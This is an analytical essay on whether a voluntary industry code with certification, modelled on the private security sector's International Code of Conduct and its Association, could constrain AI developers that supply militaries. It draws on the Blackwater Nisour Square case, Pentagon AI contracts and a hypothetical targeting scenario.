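# Could a voluntary industry code with certification constrain AI firms that sell to militaries?

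## The private security code and the AI firms that now supply militaries

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (the Code) is a set of rules for companies that guard people, buildings and convoys in places where the state is weak or at war. Companies first signed it in 2010, and the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA, or the Association) has overseen it since 2013. Governments, companies and civil society groups jointly run the Association, which is based in Geneva. It certifies and monitors companies and takes complaints about them. In most countries, joining is voluntary.

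AI developers became large military suppliers much later than private security companies did. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, hired four of the leading developers. These firms publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models, and a military customer may want something the policies forbid. The question is whether a voluntary code backed by certification could hold the firms to those limits. Private security companies have had a code of this kind, prompted by a scandal, for more than a decade.

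### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, a heavily armed convoy from Blackwater, an American security company working for the US State Department, entered Nisour Square, a traffic circle in Baghdad. The guards were trying to clear a path for diplomats, the German broadcaster DW reported, and fired on civilians with machine guns and grenade launchers. The FBI counted 14 dead. Iraqi authorities counted 17, according to the Tamil Guardian's *UN criticises Trump after pardon of Blackwater contractors responsible for Iraqi massacre*. At least 17 others were wounded.

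To charge the guards, American prosecutors used the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which lets US courts try crimes that civilians commit abroad while supporting the armed forces. In 2004, Congress extended the act to contractors of other departments whose work supports the Defense Department's mission overseas. The indictment of five guards in December 2008 was the first to use the extension, according to the Department of Justice's *Five Blackwater Employees Indicted on Manslaughter and Weapons Charges* (2008). A sixth guard pleaded guilty. Defence lawyers objected that the men had provided diplomatic rather than military services, as Hananel reported for the Associated Press.

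The defendants also argued that the State Department's own security service had tainted the evidence when it investigated the shooting. A court at first dismissed the case, and the dispute went as far as a petition to the Supreme Court, according to *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* by Buzatu, who helped steer the drafting of the Code. A jury convicted four guards in October 2014, seven years after the shooting.

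Three of the four won new sentences on appeal. In 2019 they received terms of between twelve and a half and fifteen years, and the judge, Royce Lamberth, said, "We hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions" (Department of Justice, *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square*, 2019). The fourth, Nicholas Slatten, received life without parole for first-degree murder (Department of Justice, *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder*). President Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020 (JURIST, *UN rights experts say Trump Blackwater pardons violated US obligations*, 2020). Five independent UN experts condemned the pardons, and one called the decision "an affront to justice" (UN Geneva, *US pardons Blackwater guards*, 2020).

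The same government hired the company to protect its diplomats, investigated the shooting, tried the guards and pardoned them, so the victims depended on that government at every step.

### From the Montreux Document to the Code

International law relies on states to police what happens on their own territory. Buzatu notes that this assumes a state controls its territory and that its residents mostly stay and do business there. Neither assumption held for private security companies. A firm might have its headquarters in one country, its customer in a second and its guards, of several nationalities, in a third where the courts barely worked. Industry associations had written codes of conduct for their members but could not effectively enforce them. A UN working group released a draft treaty in late 2008, but it went no further. Many developing countries backed it, while Western states opposed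 it, including the United States and Britain, where much of the industry was based.

In January 2006, twenty months before the Nisour Square killings, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began a series of talks among states about how existing law applied to private military and security companies. The killings made the talks more urgent. They produced the Montreux Document, a legally non-binding text that 17 states supported when it was adopted in September 2008. *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct* (Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser, 2016) describes its two parts. Part one restates the existing duties under international law of states that hire such companies, states where they operate and states where they are based. Part two lists 73 good practices for licensing, hiring and supervising them.

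All of this was addressed to states. At the closing meeting, company representatives pointed out that the document changed little where a state did not meet its obligations. They asked Switzerland for regulation "with teeth" that would apply to the companies themselves. Industries rarely ask for this. Buzatu, who acknowledges writing as an insider, explains that public anger at Blackwater had hurt the reputation of the whole industry, although most companies worked without incident, and that companies found it more convenient to have one clear international standard than many.

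The Swiss government and its partners began in early 2009 with separate workshops for companies, civil society groups and governments. Some company representatives doubted that a private body could investigate offences on the ground. They suggested that it should receive complaints, alert the competent authorities and suspend members for misconduct. Civil society groups wanted an international body that victims could turn to. Some also feared that a code would only endorse companies that already behaved well, while those most in need of control stayed outside it. Governments, which attended partly as customers, wanted a public register of compliant companies. Participants in all three workshops discussed having governments write the code into their contracts, so that breaking the code would also breach the contract.

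Two public drafts followed in 2010. The first would have applied everywhere, but the final text is limited to "complex environments", areas of unrest or instability where the rule of law has largely broken down and the authorities can do little about it. The drafters narrowed the scope because they did not want to undercut states that could regulate companies themselves, and because no oversight body could afford to monitor the whole world. On 9 November 2010, 58 companies signed the Code in Geneva.

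To sign the Code, a company sent the Swiss government a letter describing its services and affirming that it would follow the Code. It paid no fee and went through no substantial check. Under the Code, signing created no new legal obligations. More than 700 companies had signed within three years, and people in every group complained that signatories were getting a kind of licence without proving anything. The drafters had postponed the oversight body because they had not agreed on how it should handle grievances and wanted companies to start adapting in the meantime.

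### The Association

The day after the signing, the companies, governments and civil society groups each elected three people to a committee that would design the oversight body. The work took about twice as long as planned in the Code. The committee's first draft, in January 2012, allowed only companies to be members but gave all three groups seats on the board. It drew more than 800 comments. The second draft, a year later, allowed governments and civil society groups to be members and vote as well. The parties agreed on the founding articles in February 2013, and the Association opened that September.

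Its members still fall into those three groups. At the end of October 2025, ICoCA (2025) counted eight governments, 60 civil society groups and 177 companies, some of them affiliates without full membership. Since companies far outnumber governments, the general assembly can pass a motion only if each group separately approves it.

The board has twelve seats, four each for companies, civil society and governments. Under the founding articles, a decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group. Any three directors from the same group can therefore block a decision, even if the other nine want it. This rule pushes the board towards consensus, but it also lets the companies veto decisions by the body that supervises them. The government directors are not neutral either. ICoCA describes its member governments as clients, regulators and donors. In late 2025 Switzerland, Britain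 and the United States held three of the government seats, and the fourth was vacant.

The founding articles give the Association three tasks. It certifies companies by assessing whether their internal systems and policies meet the requirements of the Code. It monitors certified companies' performance through their written reports, information from public and other sources, and field visits. It also handles complaints that a company has violated the Code, including complaints that the company's own grievance procedure is unfair, inaccessible or useless to the person harmed.

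### What AI developers sell to militaries

The newer trade is in large AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models read and produce text, analyse documents and images, write software and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The firms were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model works through a series of steps by itself, for a variety of missions. The Pentagon did not specify which missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

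A contract's ceiling is the most the department can spend, and the sum it commits can be much smaller. When the department awarded OpenAI its contract in June 2025, a month before the joint announcement, it committed just under $2 million. HigherGov's contract record, *HQ08832590012*, still showed about that sum at the end of March 2026. At this stage, the contracts were worth more to the firms as a way into the military than as income.

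OpenAI and the Pentagon described the same contract differently. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, easier access to data on purchasing, and cyber defence, and said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. In its contract notice, the Pentagon referred to national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Anthropic promised prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on the department's data, and help in anticipating how adversaries might use AI. xAI announced that it would build custom models for national security customers and offer them in classified settings, as Fortune (2025) reported.

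More detail emerged in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four firms had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four contracts provide for the company and the department to share information with each other. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract also lets the company's engineers work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each part of the world.

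One of the released documents, whose status is disputed, would have required OpenAI to supply models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said it was not the final version, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The final text is not public, but by OpenAI's own account, the department asked for such models.

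Militaries often get a model through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a military system. The best-known is Palantir, a data-analysis company. In July 2025, Anthropic described Claude as already part of Palantir's workflows on classified networks. Claude Gov, a version made for national security agencies, ran on Amazon's cloud service. The Pentagon also places commercial models inside platforms that its staff already use, and CDAO named several, including Advana and the Maven Smart System. An officer using one of these platforms may rely on a developer's model without dealing with the developer.

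Outsiders can see even less of the work when it is done on classified networks, the closed computer systems on which the military handles its secrets. OpenAI's amendment of February 2026 allowed its models to be used on these networks. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified use with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (The Decoder, *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*). Anthropic was not included, after a quarrel with the Pentagon over limits on military use. US senator Elizabeth Warren, who had already written to the defence secretary about military AI in March (Warren, 2026), complained in another letter to him that the department had given "virtually no details" of the terms. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, added that spring that the Pentagon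 itself may lack the data to check how many military AI systems perform, because they are proprietary.

### Guards and models

An AI developer with a contract of this sort is in roughly the same position as Blackwater in 2007. It is a private company, its customer is a state, and the people its work may harm live in another country and have no contract with either. In the terms of the Montreux Document, the United States is both the hiring state and the home state in each case, so the government with the most power over the company also wants its services. The company's work can contribute directly to harm. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026 that the US command for the Middle East used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

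The plainest difference is that a security company's own employees do the work, while an AI developer's customer operates the model. Blackwater's guards fired the shots in Nisour Square. A security company chooses, trains and directs its guards, can dismiss them, and can ask them what happened if something goes wrong. With a model, an analyst or officer asks the question and decides what to do with the answer, and the developer may be neither present nor informed. Survivors in Nisour Square could see who was shooting at them, but the family of someone killed in an airstrike has no way to tell whether a model helped to pick the target, or whose model it was. The developer may not know either. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

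Still, an AI developer can influence and observe how its product is used more than a rifle maker can after a sale. The developer's training affects how readily the model refuses requests, which is why the wording about refusal rates mattered to both sides. If its engineers sit with a military command, they may also learn a good deal about what the model does there. It is hard to judge from outside how much OpenAI can see or stop under its own contract, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment.

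## What it would mean for a voluntary code to constrain a firm

A code constrains a firm if the firm acts differently than it would have without the code. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done, so people tend to measure easier things, such as signatures, written policies, or how members compare with other firms. All of these can look good even when the code has changed nothing.

Signing a code is the weakest evidence that it constrains a firm. Hundreds of security companies signed the Code by sending a letter, and AI developers have made promises with almost as little effort. In 2023 a group of them made voluntary commitments to the White House, but the government had created no mechanism to monitor the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's conduct since then, and the scores ranged from 13% for Apple to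 83% for OpenAI. Even the high score does not show that the promise mattered, because OpenAI might have done the same things without it. Written policies are only slightly better evidence, because a security company can have an excellent policy on the use of force that its guards have never read.

Comparing members with non-members can overstate a code's effect, because better firms may be more likely to join (the selection effect). Suppose members have two serious incidents per hundred contracts and other companies have six. If the members already had only two before they joined, the code has not improved their conduct, although a buyer could still use the membership list to find safer companies. Political scientists have debated the same problem with treaties. States generally keep the treaties they sign, but von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the commitment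 compels them or whether they comply because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that both can be true of the same treaty.

An AI developer that already forbids a use does not change its behaviour by signing a code that also forbids it. The code would constrain the developer if it later wanted to drop its own rule, or a customer pressed it to, and membership prevented it from doing so.

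### How a voluntary code becomes binding

A code is voluntary if no law requires a firm to join, but it can still acquire legal force. The simplest way, which participants in the Code's early workshops discussed, is for the customer to write the code into the contract. The customer can then demand a correction or end the deal if the firm breaks the code. But usually only the two parties can enforce a contract, so the people harmed by a breach gain little, and the customer may choose to overlook it. A supplier may also fail to get the limits it asks for. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected them and demanded a lawful-use clause, which lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

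A procurement rule puts the same term into every contract of a certain kind. In *Private Security Companies and Shared Responsibility*, MacLeod (2015) traces the American rule for security companies to Section 833 of the 2011 defence authorisation act, which required the Defense Department to apply business and operational standards when hiring and managing them. The department helped to develop one such standard, PSC.1, a management-system standard for judging whether a company has suitable policies and procedures. Since May 2012 every department contract for private security abroad has required companies to conform to PSC.1, so a company can ignore it only by giving up that work.

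Congress wrote this law to bind the buyer. A ministry can rewrite its own purchasing rules when they become inconvenient, but it cannot repeal a statute. The department made only PSC.1 compulsory, a standard that draws on the Code but does not replace the Association's monitoring or complaints procedure.

Britain also adopted PSC.1, but said only that it would "urge" private clients to hire companies seeking certification. MacLeod calls the arrangement "self-regulation-plus", because governments take part in it and can require it in their contracts. She warns that it may also let governments evade their duty to protect human rights. A legislature could go further and require the firms themselves to follow a code, which would then be ordinary regulation.

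### Codes as clubs

Most firms that join a code do so without any such law, and Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, explain why by treating voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. In economics, a club good is something many people can enjoy at once but whose owner can exclude outsiders, like a golf course. A voluntary programme offers its members a reputation. Some customers, investors and regulators would favour a careful firm if they could recognise one, and membership lets them do so. In return, members follow the rules, which usually costs them much more than any fee.

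When a firm announces that it behaves well, outsiders often cannot check the claim, and the firm may go back on it. The rules of an industry code are harder to change than one company's policy. This is the main attraction of a code for AI developers, who write their own usage policies and can rewrite them.

A club member that ignores the rules still benefits from the club's reputation, and if enough members do this, the reputation becomes worthless. Potoski and Prakash list three defences against this, which they call "swords": outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions. Demanding rules make membership more valuable but put many firms off. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe this tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs.

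The club's audience also has to reward its members. Customers may say they value good conduct but then buy the cheaper product, or leave others to pay for that conduct. Some punish firms for staying out without rewarding those that join. Governments occasionally oppose a club. According to Potoski and Prakash, the Nordic governments opposed the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, in an area that some governments wanted to regulate themselves. A defence ministry has at least as strong a reason to object to private rules on the use of force.

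*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, an earlier paper by Potoski and Prakash, says the "fundamental test" of a programme is whether joining improves members' performance beyond what they would otherwise have achieved. Some programmes have passed this test and others have failed.

### The targeting case

A hypothetical example can help test the private security model on AI. A developer joins a code that requires a human to decide on each target before an attack. It sells its AI model to an integrator, which builds it into a targeting system on a defence ministry's classified network. The system uses the AI model to produce lists of proposed targets from intelligence reports, and an officer is supposed to examine every entry.

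The officers do this for some weeks. Then the fighting intensifies, the lists grow longer, and one unit starts approving targets fifty at a time. The system still records an officer's name beside each approval. Nobody tells the integrator or the developer. People living near the targets notice only that there are more strikes.

The example is close to current practice. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) describes software of roughly this kind. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that AI leaves people less time to intervene, so human approval may not be enough to keep them in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

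The developer signed the code, but the unit's officers did not. The developer has done nothing new, since it is supplying the same model under the same contract. A code can cover this case only if it gives the developer duties of its own, such as selling on condition that the customer reviews each target, checking whether the customer does, and withdrawing the model if it does not.

### The six premises

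The argument for copying the private security model has six premises:

1. **The rules name conduct that someone can check.** An auditor can establish whether a guard has had weapons training. It is less clear what counts as a human decision when an officer approves fifty targets with one click.
2. **A certificate shows that a firm follows the rules.** If it shows only that the firm has good procedures, the developer in the targeting case could keep its certificate throughout.
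3. **An outsider can see breaches.** Someone other than the firm and its customer has to be able to learn of the bulk approvals, which happen on a closed network.
4. **Those harmed can complain, and the overseeing body punishes breaches.** A bereaved family would need to know that a model was involved, and whose it was.
5. **Buyers reward certified firms.** The ministry has to prefer a certified developer, or a law has to make it do so.
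6. **Buyers cannot easily turn to firms outside the code.** This looks doubtful for the Pentagon, which told reporters in September 2026 that it had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to other developers, as Vincent reported.

Some of these can partly make up for one another. For example, a good complaints procedure may reveal what monitoring has missed. It is much harder to make up for buyers who do not care about the certificate, because a firm can then lose it without losing sales.

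MacLeod drew up a similar list for the security industry in 2015. It includes competent auditors, clients who understand what a certificate covers, and a way to deal with "rogue" companies that never seek one.

### When it pays to keep a rule

A simple formula shows how the premises work together. A firm that cares only about money will keep a costly rule when

p × L > g

Here p is the chance that someone discovers a breach and the overseeing body upholds the finding, L is the business the firm would lose if it lost its certificate, and g is what it gains from the breach. Checkable rules, visible breaches and a working complaints procedure all raise p. L is higher when buyers insist on the certificate and have no alternative to certified firms.

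The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the developer in the targeting case saves $10 million by not checking how the ministry uses its model, and would lose $100 million of business (L) if it lost its certificate. If outsiders have a one in ten chance of discovering the bulk approvals, and the overseeing body would uphold half of the resulting complaints, p is 5%. The expected loss is then $5 million, less than the $10 million gain, so the developer does not check. It would start to check if p rose above 10%, or if p stayed at 5% and L rose above $200 million.

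L can be very small. After the Nisour Square shooting, Blackwater's trade association began investigating the firm under the association's code. Blackwater left, changed its name and kept winning US government contracts, as MacLeod recounts. Punishment by the state can also be too light. *profitable misconduct* (2026) gives several reasons, among them that authorities fear harming innocent stakeholders and that political forces may protect "important" corporations. A developer whose model a military depends on could expect some of the same protection.

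The formula so far assumes that the buyer is at worst indifferent to the rule. A buyer that dislikes the rule may punish the firm for keeping it, which calls for another term, b, for the business the firm would lose in this way:

p × L > g + b

If insisting on a separate decision for each target would cost the developer $60 million in cancelled ministry work, the right-hand side rises from $10 million to $70 million, and p has to exceed 70%. If the ministry's retaliation cost $90 million or more, the developer would gain nothing by keeping the rule even if discovery were certain. Better monitoring would not help in that case, and L would have to be larger or b smaller.

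Anthropic has faced a penalty of this kind. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A US appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, a month after another judge struck down a parallel designation made under a different law.

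A ministry that punishes a developer for keeping a rule is unlikely to drop that developer for losing its certificate, so the loss L has to come from other customers. Unlike a security company that depends on government contracts, AI developers also sell to businesses and the public. If banks and hospitals refused to buy from a developer that had lost its certificate, L could be large even if the ministry kept buying. But they would have to care how a military uses the model, and they may not.

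### Norms and staff pressure

The formula leaves out firms' motives other than money. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge a rival, sociological account, in which firms in an industry share norms and teach one another what is acceptable, with less need for audits and penalties. Some firms break rules because they lack the knowledge or staff to follow them, and they need help more than punishment. MacLeod thinks PSC.1 might work through norms, because a company that must assess risks to human rights alongside its other business risks may come to respect those rights out of habit.

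The formula alone does not easily explain Anthropic's conduct. The company had no certificate to lose, so p × L was zero, yet it kept its limits at great expense. According to Defense News, Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It may also have been thinking of its employees or its civilian customers, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

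Other AI firms may feel less strongly. Nobody in the industry who was interviewed for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) called the ethics of military AI an absolute "deal breaker", though one said that their firm would probably refuse to build something "of a uniquely military capability". The study concluded that a small group of Google employees, whose objections had drawn wide press coverage, did not represent the industry. The interviews took place before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which showed what a firm could lose by refusing.

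A code does not constrain a developer that would have refused to support bulk approvals anyway. But it might strengthen the norms behind such a refusal, for instance by giving employees a public promise they can hold their managers to.

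## What the rules forbid, and what rules for military AI could forbid

Most of the Code's 70 paragraphs concern what a security company's own staff do. The current version, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), requires guards to take all reasonable steps to avoid force and never to use more than is strictly necessary. They may use firearms against people only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. Each company must write its own rules for the use of force that follow these limits, and agree on them with its client.

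A company may guard, transport or question detainees only if a state has specifically hired it for that work and its staff have training in the relevant law. Other guards may hold someone who threatens or attacks them, their clients or the property they protect, but they must hand the person over to the authorities at the earliest opportunity. The Code bans torture without exception, even in war or on a superior's orders. A company that reasonably suspects torture must report it to the client and to the authorities of at least one country concerned.

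Other rules deal with management. Companies may not employ anyone under 18 in security work. Before arming a guard, they must check for relevant convictions, a dishonourable discharge or a dismissal for conduct that breaks the Code. The guard must also complete training on the type and model of weapon they will carry. If a guard fires a weapon outside training, or someone is hurt or attacked, the company must investigate. Its report must give the time and place, the people involved, the injuries, the circumstances and the company's response. The client receives a copy, and so do the authorities where the law requires it, but the rule does not entitle victims to one.

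Companies must also vet their subcontractors and write the Code into their contracts. This has been hard to supervise. At a board meeting in April 2026, the Association listed oversight of the smaller firms that certified companies hire as a priority (minutes, ICoCA 2026).

### Contracts and clients

Under paragraph 20, a company may not knowingly enter a contract if carrying it out would "directly and materially conflict" with the Code or the law, including human rights law. The company cannot use a contractual obligation as an excuse to break the Code, and it must follow the Code even if the client's contract doesn't mention it.

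ICoCA applied paragraph 20 at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where UN experts had alleged human rights violations. Its staff visited in December 2024 and interviewed guards, managers, police and local people. ICoCA concluded that the certified company guarding the mine was not violating the paragraph, and found no credible evidence implicating the company in abuses. The review did not investigate the conduct of the public security forces at the mine. A similar review of an AI developer would examine the developer's work but not the conduct of the officers who choose the targets.

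Paragraph 25 goes further by requiring companies to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights law or international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. This rule is minor for a guarding company, which mainly sells its guards' work, but it would be the most important rule in the Code for an AI developer, because other people operate the developer's product.

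But paragraph 25 requires only that the customer's uses be lawful. A developer could follow it by guarding against unlawful uses and still accept a lawful-use clause. A code for military AI would have to add limits like Anthropic's, which rule out some uses whether or not they are lawful.

### The end of the "complex environments" limit

In 2010 the drafters who wanted a narrow scope won, and the Code applied only in complex environments. The December 2021 version no longer has that limit. Under paragraph 13, the Code now applies to security services wherever there is a risk of human rights abuses, breaches of humanitarian law or harm to civilians, with complex environments as just one example.

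This change makes the Code a better model for AI. A developer's staff and servers, and the officers who approve the targets, may all be thousands of kilometres from the fighting. Under the old limit, a developer could have argued that it performed its service in a peaceful country. The wider scope also makes the drafters' worry about cost relevant again, since the Association's companies were working in 97 countries by April 2026.

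### Rules that an auditor can check

An auditor can check many of the Code's rules from a company's files, which should show a guard's age, the result of a background check, the date of a weapons course and the terms of a subcontract. The files are not enough to determine whether a guard who fired faced an imminent threat, because someone has to hear witnesses and judge what was necessary.

The Code partly avoids this problem by pairing the rule that needs judgement with a reporting rule. A company must write a report whenever a guard fires a weapon outside training, even if the shot was justified. People nearby hear the shot, so they know a report should exist, but nobody outside the customer's network notices when a model adds a name to a list of targets.

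### Whether the Code already covers AI

ICoCA writes on its blog that the Code "was not written in an age of drones and data lakes". Even so, the Code defines a provider broadly, as any company whose business includes security services, however the company describes itself. Its open-ended list of these services includes intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in support of armed forces, and operating and maintaining weapons systems.

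The Association believes this already covers some technology firms. Its policy brief, *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* (2025), classifies technology companies that provide intelligence, cybersecurity or surveillance as security providers, and gives Palantir's AI-enhanced analytics as an example of such work. A longer ICoCA report with the same title adds that in a conflict such technology can "assist in making targeting decisions".

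On this reading, the integrator in the targeting case is a security provider. The developer is harder to classify because it sells a general-purpose model that another firm turns into a targeting system, which looks more like supplying a component than providing a security service. The argument for counting the developer as a security provider would be stronger if its engineers worked alongside officers at a military command.

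In *AI Broke the Code*, the law professor Asaf Lubin is more sceptical. He argues that the definition of security services still assumes that armed staff are physically present. His main example is Anduril, an American company that makes drones, surveillance towers and software that combines sensor data. He accepts that some of its work may already count as support for armed forces, but sees a large grey zone around products that move between commercial, police and military use. A fuller version of the essay (Lubin 2025) adds that the Code is even less likely to cover the cloud, satellite and data-centre companies on which military surveillance and targeting depend. Lubin would define security services by their effects.

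Lubin also objects that paragraph 25 covers how customers use a product, although its makers may have settled much of what matters when they designed it. In the targeting case, for example, someone at the integrator decided that an officer could select fifty targets and approve them with one click. A rule about use applies only once an officer does this, and someone then has to find out. A rule about design could require the integrator to leave that function out, and an auditor could check the software before any fighting began.

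Lubin's third objection is that paragraph 25 relies on unclear law. The treaties on the conduct of war have little to do with data protection, and human rights law lets states restrict privacy on grounds of national security. Under the Code, companies cannot use national security as an excuse for war crimes and other serious crimes, but he notes that there is no broader ban on such excuses. A rule against mass surveillance that only referred to existing law would have the same exceptions.

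The Association's consultation partly supports him. Experts at a workshop in March 2025 thought the definition might be too narrow, because it does not explicitly mention services such as cloud computing and because its focus on use leaves out most of a product's development. ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance* (2025) records that they discussed whether to revise the whole Code, add technical terms to existing paragraphs, or change only the indicators used to assess compliance. They also questioned whether it made sense to "chase" technology companies by amending the Code.

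The Code binds only companies that join, so the definition matters less than this debate suggests. It does affect how a developer could take part, because the Association admits non-voting observers but does not allow security providers to be observers. A developer outside the definition could therefore become an observer without submitting to the Code, while a developer that met the definition would have to join as a member or affiliate and accept monitoring.

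### The toolkit and the unrevised Code

The Association's work on technology has so far mostly produced advice for security companies that use it. Every member and affiliate advertised at least one digital service in 2024, up from 68.5% two years earlier, according to the policy brief. The brief also reports that most security companies lack the knowledge to use advanced technology responsibly.

In November 2024 the Association and ICT4Peace, a Geneva think tank, published a toolkit for these companies. Four of its twelve parts cover collecting, storing, securing and destroying data. Others cover surveillance, biased algorithms, labour rights and complaints. Its guidance on bias recommends keeping human oversight of critical decisions and defining who reviews them. This would be sensible advice for the officers in the targeting case, but the toolkit was written for security companies, and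 its guidance is not an enforced rule.

In a research project on drones, students at the Geneva Graduate Institute went further, recommending that the Code cover drones, AI and other surveillance technology, and that it define providers more broadly. According to ICoCA's summary, the new definition would include technology companies that test warfare technology in conflict areas while giving military aid to the parties. That might cover a drone maker that tests its products at the front, but it would not clearly cover a developer that sells a finished model to an integrator in its own country.

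The Association aims to add standards for new technology to the Code by 2030, but there was no sign of such a revision by its board meeting in April 2026. Minutes from ICoCA (2026) show that its staff proposed three other amendments in October 2025, on discrimination, the wording of the rules on force, and how companies publicise their complaints procedures. No director objected. In November the staff described the amendments to the board as "non-substantive", and in December the proposals went to the members for a vote.

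One of the amendments could matter for AI anyway, because it would delete the words "when hiring personnel" from paragraph 42's ban on discrimination. The policy brief already cites the paragraph as a safeguard against biased algorithms, although the 2021 text covers only recruitment. Without those words, the ban could also apply to a surveillance system that singles out members of an ethnic group.

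### Duties on the developer and limits on the customer

A code for AI suppliers would need rules of its own. Four obvious candidates are a ban on lethal use without a human decision, a ban on mass domestic surveillance, testing before deployment, and incident reports. The first two restrict what the customer does, while the other two mainly concern the supplier. Each can be worded either way:

| Rule | As a limit on the customer | As a duty on the developer |
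|---|---|---|
| No lethal use without a human decision | An officer decides on each target before an attack | Sell for targeting only if the contract requires separate decisions, and suspend the model if the customer stops making them |
| No mass domestic surveillance | Agencies do not run the model on the population's data in bulk | Refuse contracts for this work and do not adapt a model to it |
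| Testing before deployment | The ministry does not use a system that failed its tests | Test the model for its intended task, keep the results and disclose known faults |
| Incident reports | Units tell the supplier about errors and harm | Investigate, and report to the body that oversees the code |

The developer's duties are easier to enforce because the developer has signed the code and holds most of the records. An overseeing body can ask the developer for contracts and test results, but it has no authority over a military officer.

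Yet a developer can perform some of these duties perfectly without preventing the harm, because safety also depends on how officers use the system. Suppose testing correctly shows that one proposed target in twenty is wrong, and the developer discloses this. Officers who examine each entry may catch most of the mistakes. If they approve fifty at a time without looking, each approval will let through two or three wrong targets on average.

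Incident reporting raises a different difficulty, because an AI developer may never hear about a mistaken strike. The Code's reporting rule covers events involving a company's own personnel, who can tell their managers what happened. If AI developers had to report only "known incidents", the duty would be easy to meet and would give them a reason to avoid finding out. The contract would have to require the client to inform the developer. Security companies send their reports to the client, but here the client would already know about the incident, so the developer would have to report to someone else.

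The ban on mass domestic surveillance is hard to word because it has to define how many people make surveillance "mass", and whether "domestic" covers foreigners living in the country or citizens abroad. A model used to summarise ten thousand messages usually cannot determine whose they are or how the agency obtained them. An auditor could check whether a developer had signed a contract for a surveillance programme, but would find it much harder to confirm that an agency had never used a general-purpose model for one.

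A code could more simply forbid certain sales altogether. Lubin mentions a UN draft of March 2025 that would prohibit contracting out combat operations, detention and interrogation. Earlier versions also listed intelligence collection. A code could similarly bar developers from supplying models for selecting targets. Auditors could check contracts against this rule, but a customer might still use a model bought for summarising intelligence to draw up a target list. The ban would also make firms that want military work less likely to join the code.

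### What governments have agreed

Governments have produced several texts on military AI, all of them non-binding. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of other states have endorsed. It calls on armed forces to review the legality of AI systems, test them throughout their working lives and train staff not to trust them too readily. It also says that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. It does not require a person to decide on each target.

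The same year, the Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul is firmer about human control, especially over decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons it calls for "appropriate" human involvement, which a commander could interpret in many ways. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert group initiated by the Netherlands, published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. Its central idea, which is close to Lubin's, is that legal and ethical requirements should shape a system from the design stage onwards.

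At the RCRC Conference (2024), the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement drew up a resolution on autonomous weapons. It restates the principle that armed forces may use new weapons only in compliance with humanitarian law. It is unclear how far this principle restricts software that proposes targets but leaves the attack to people. Lubin points out that lawyers disagree about whether such software is a weapon, and so whether states must review it before use.

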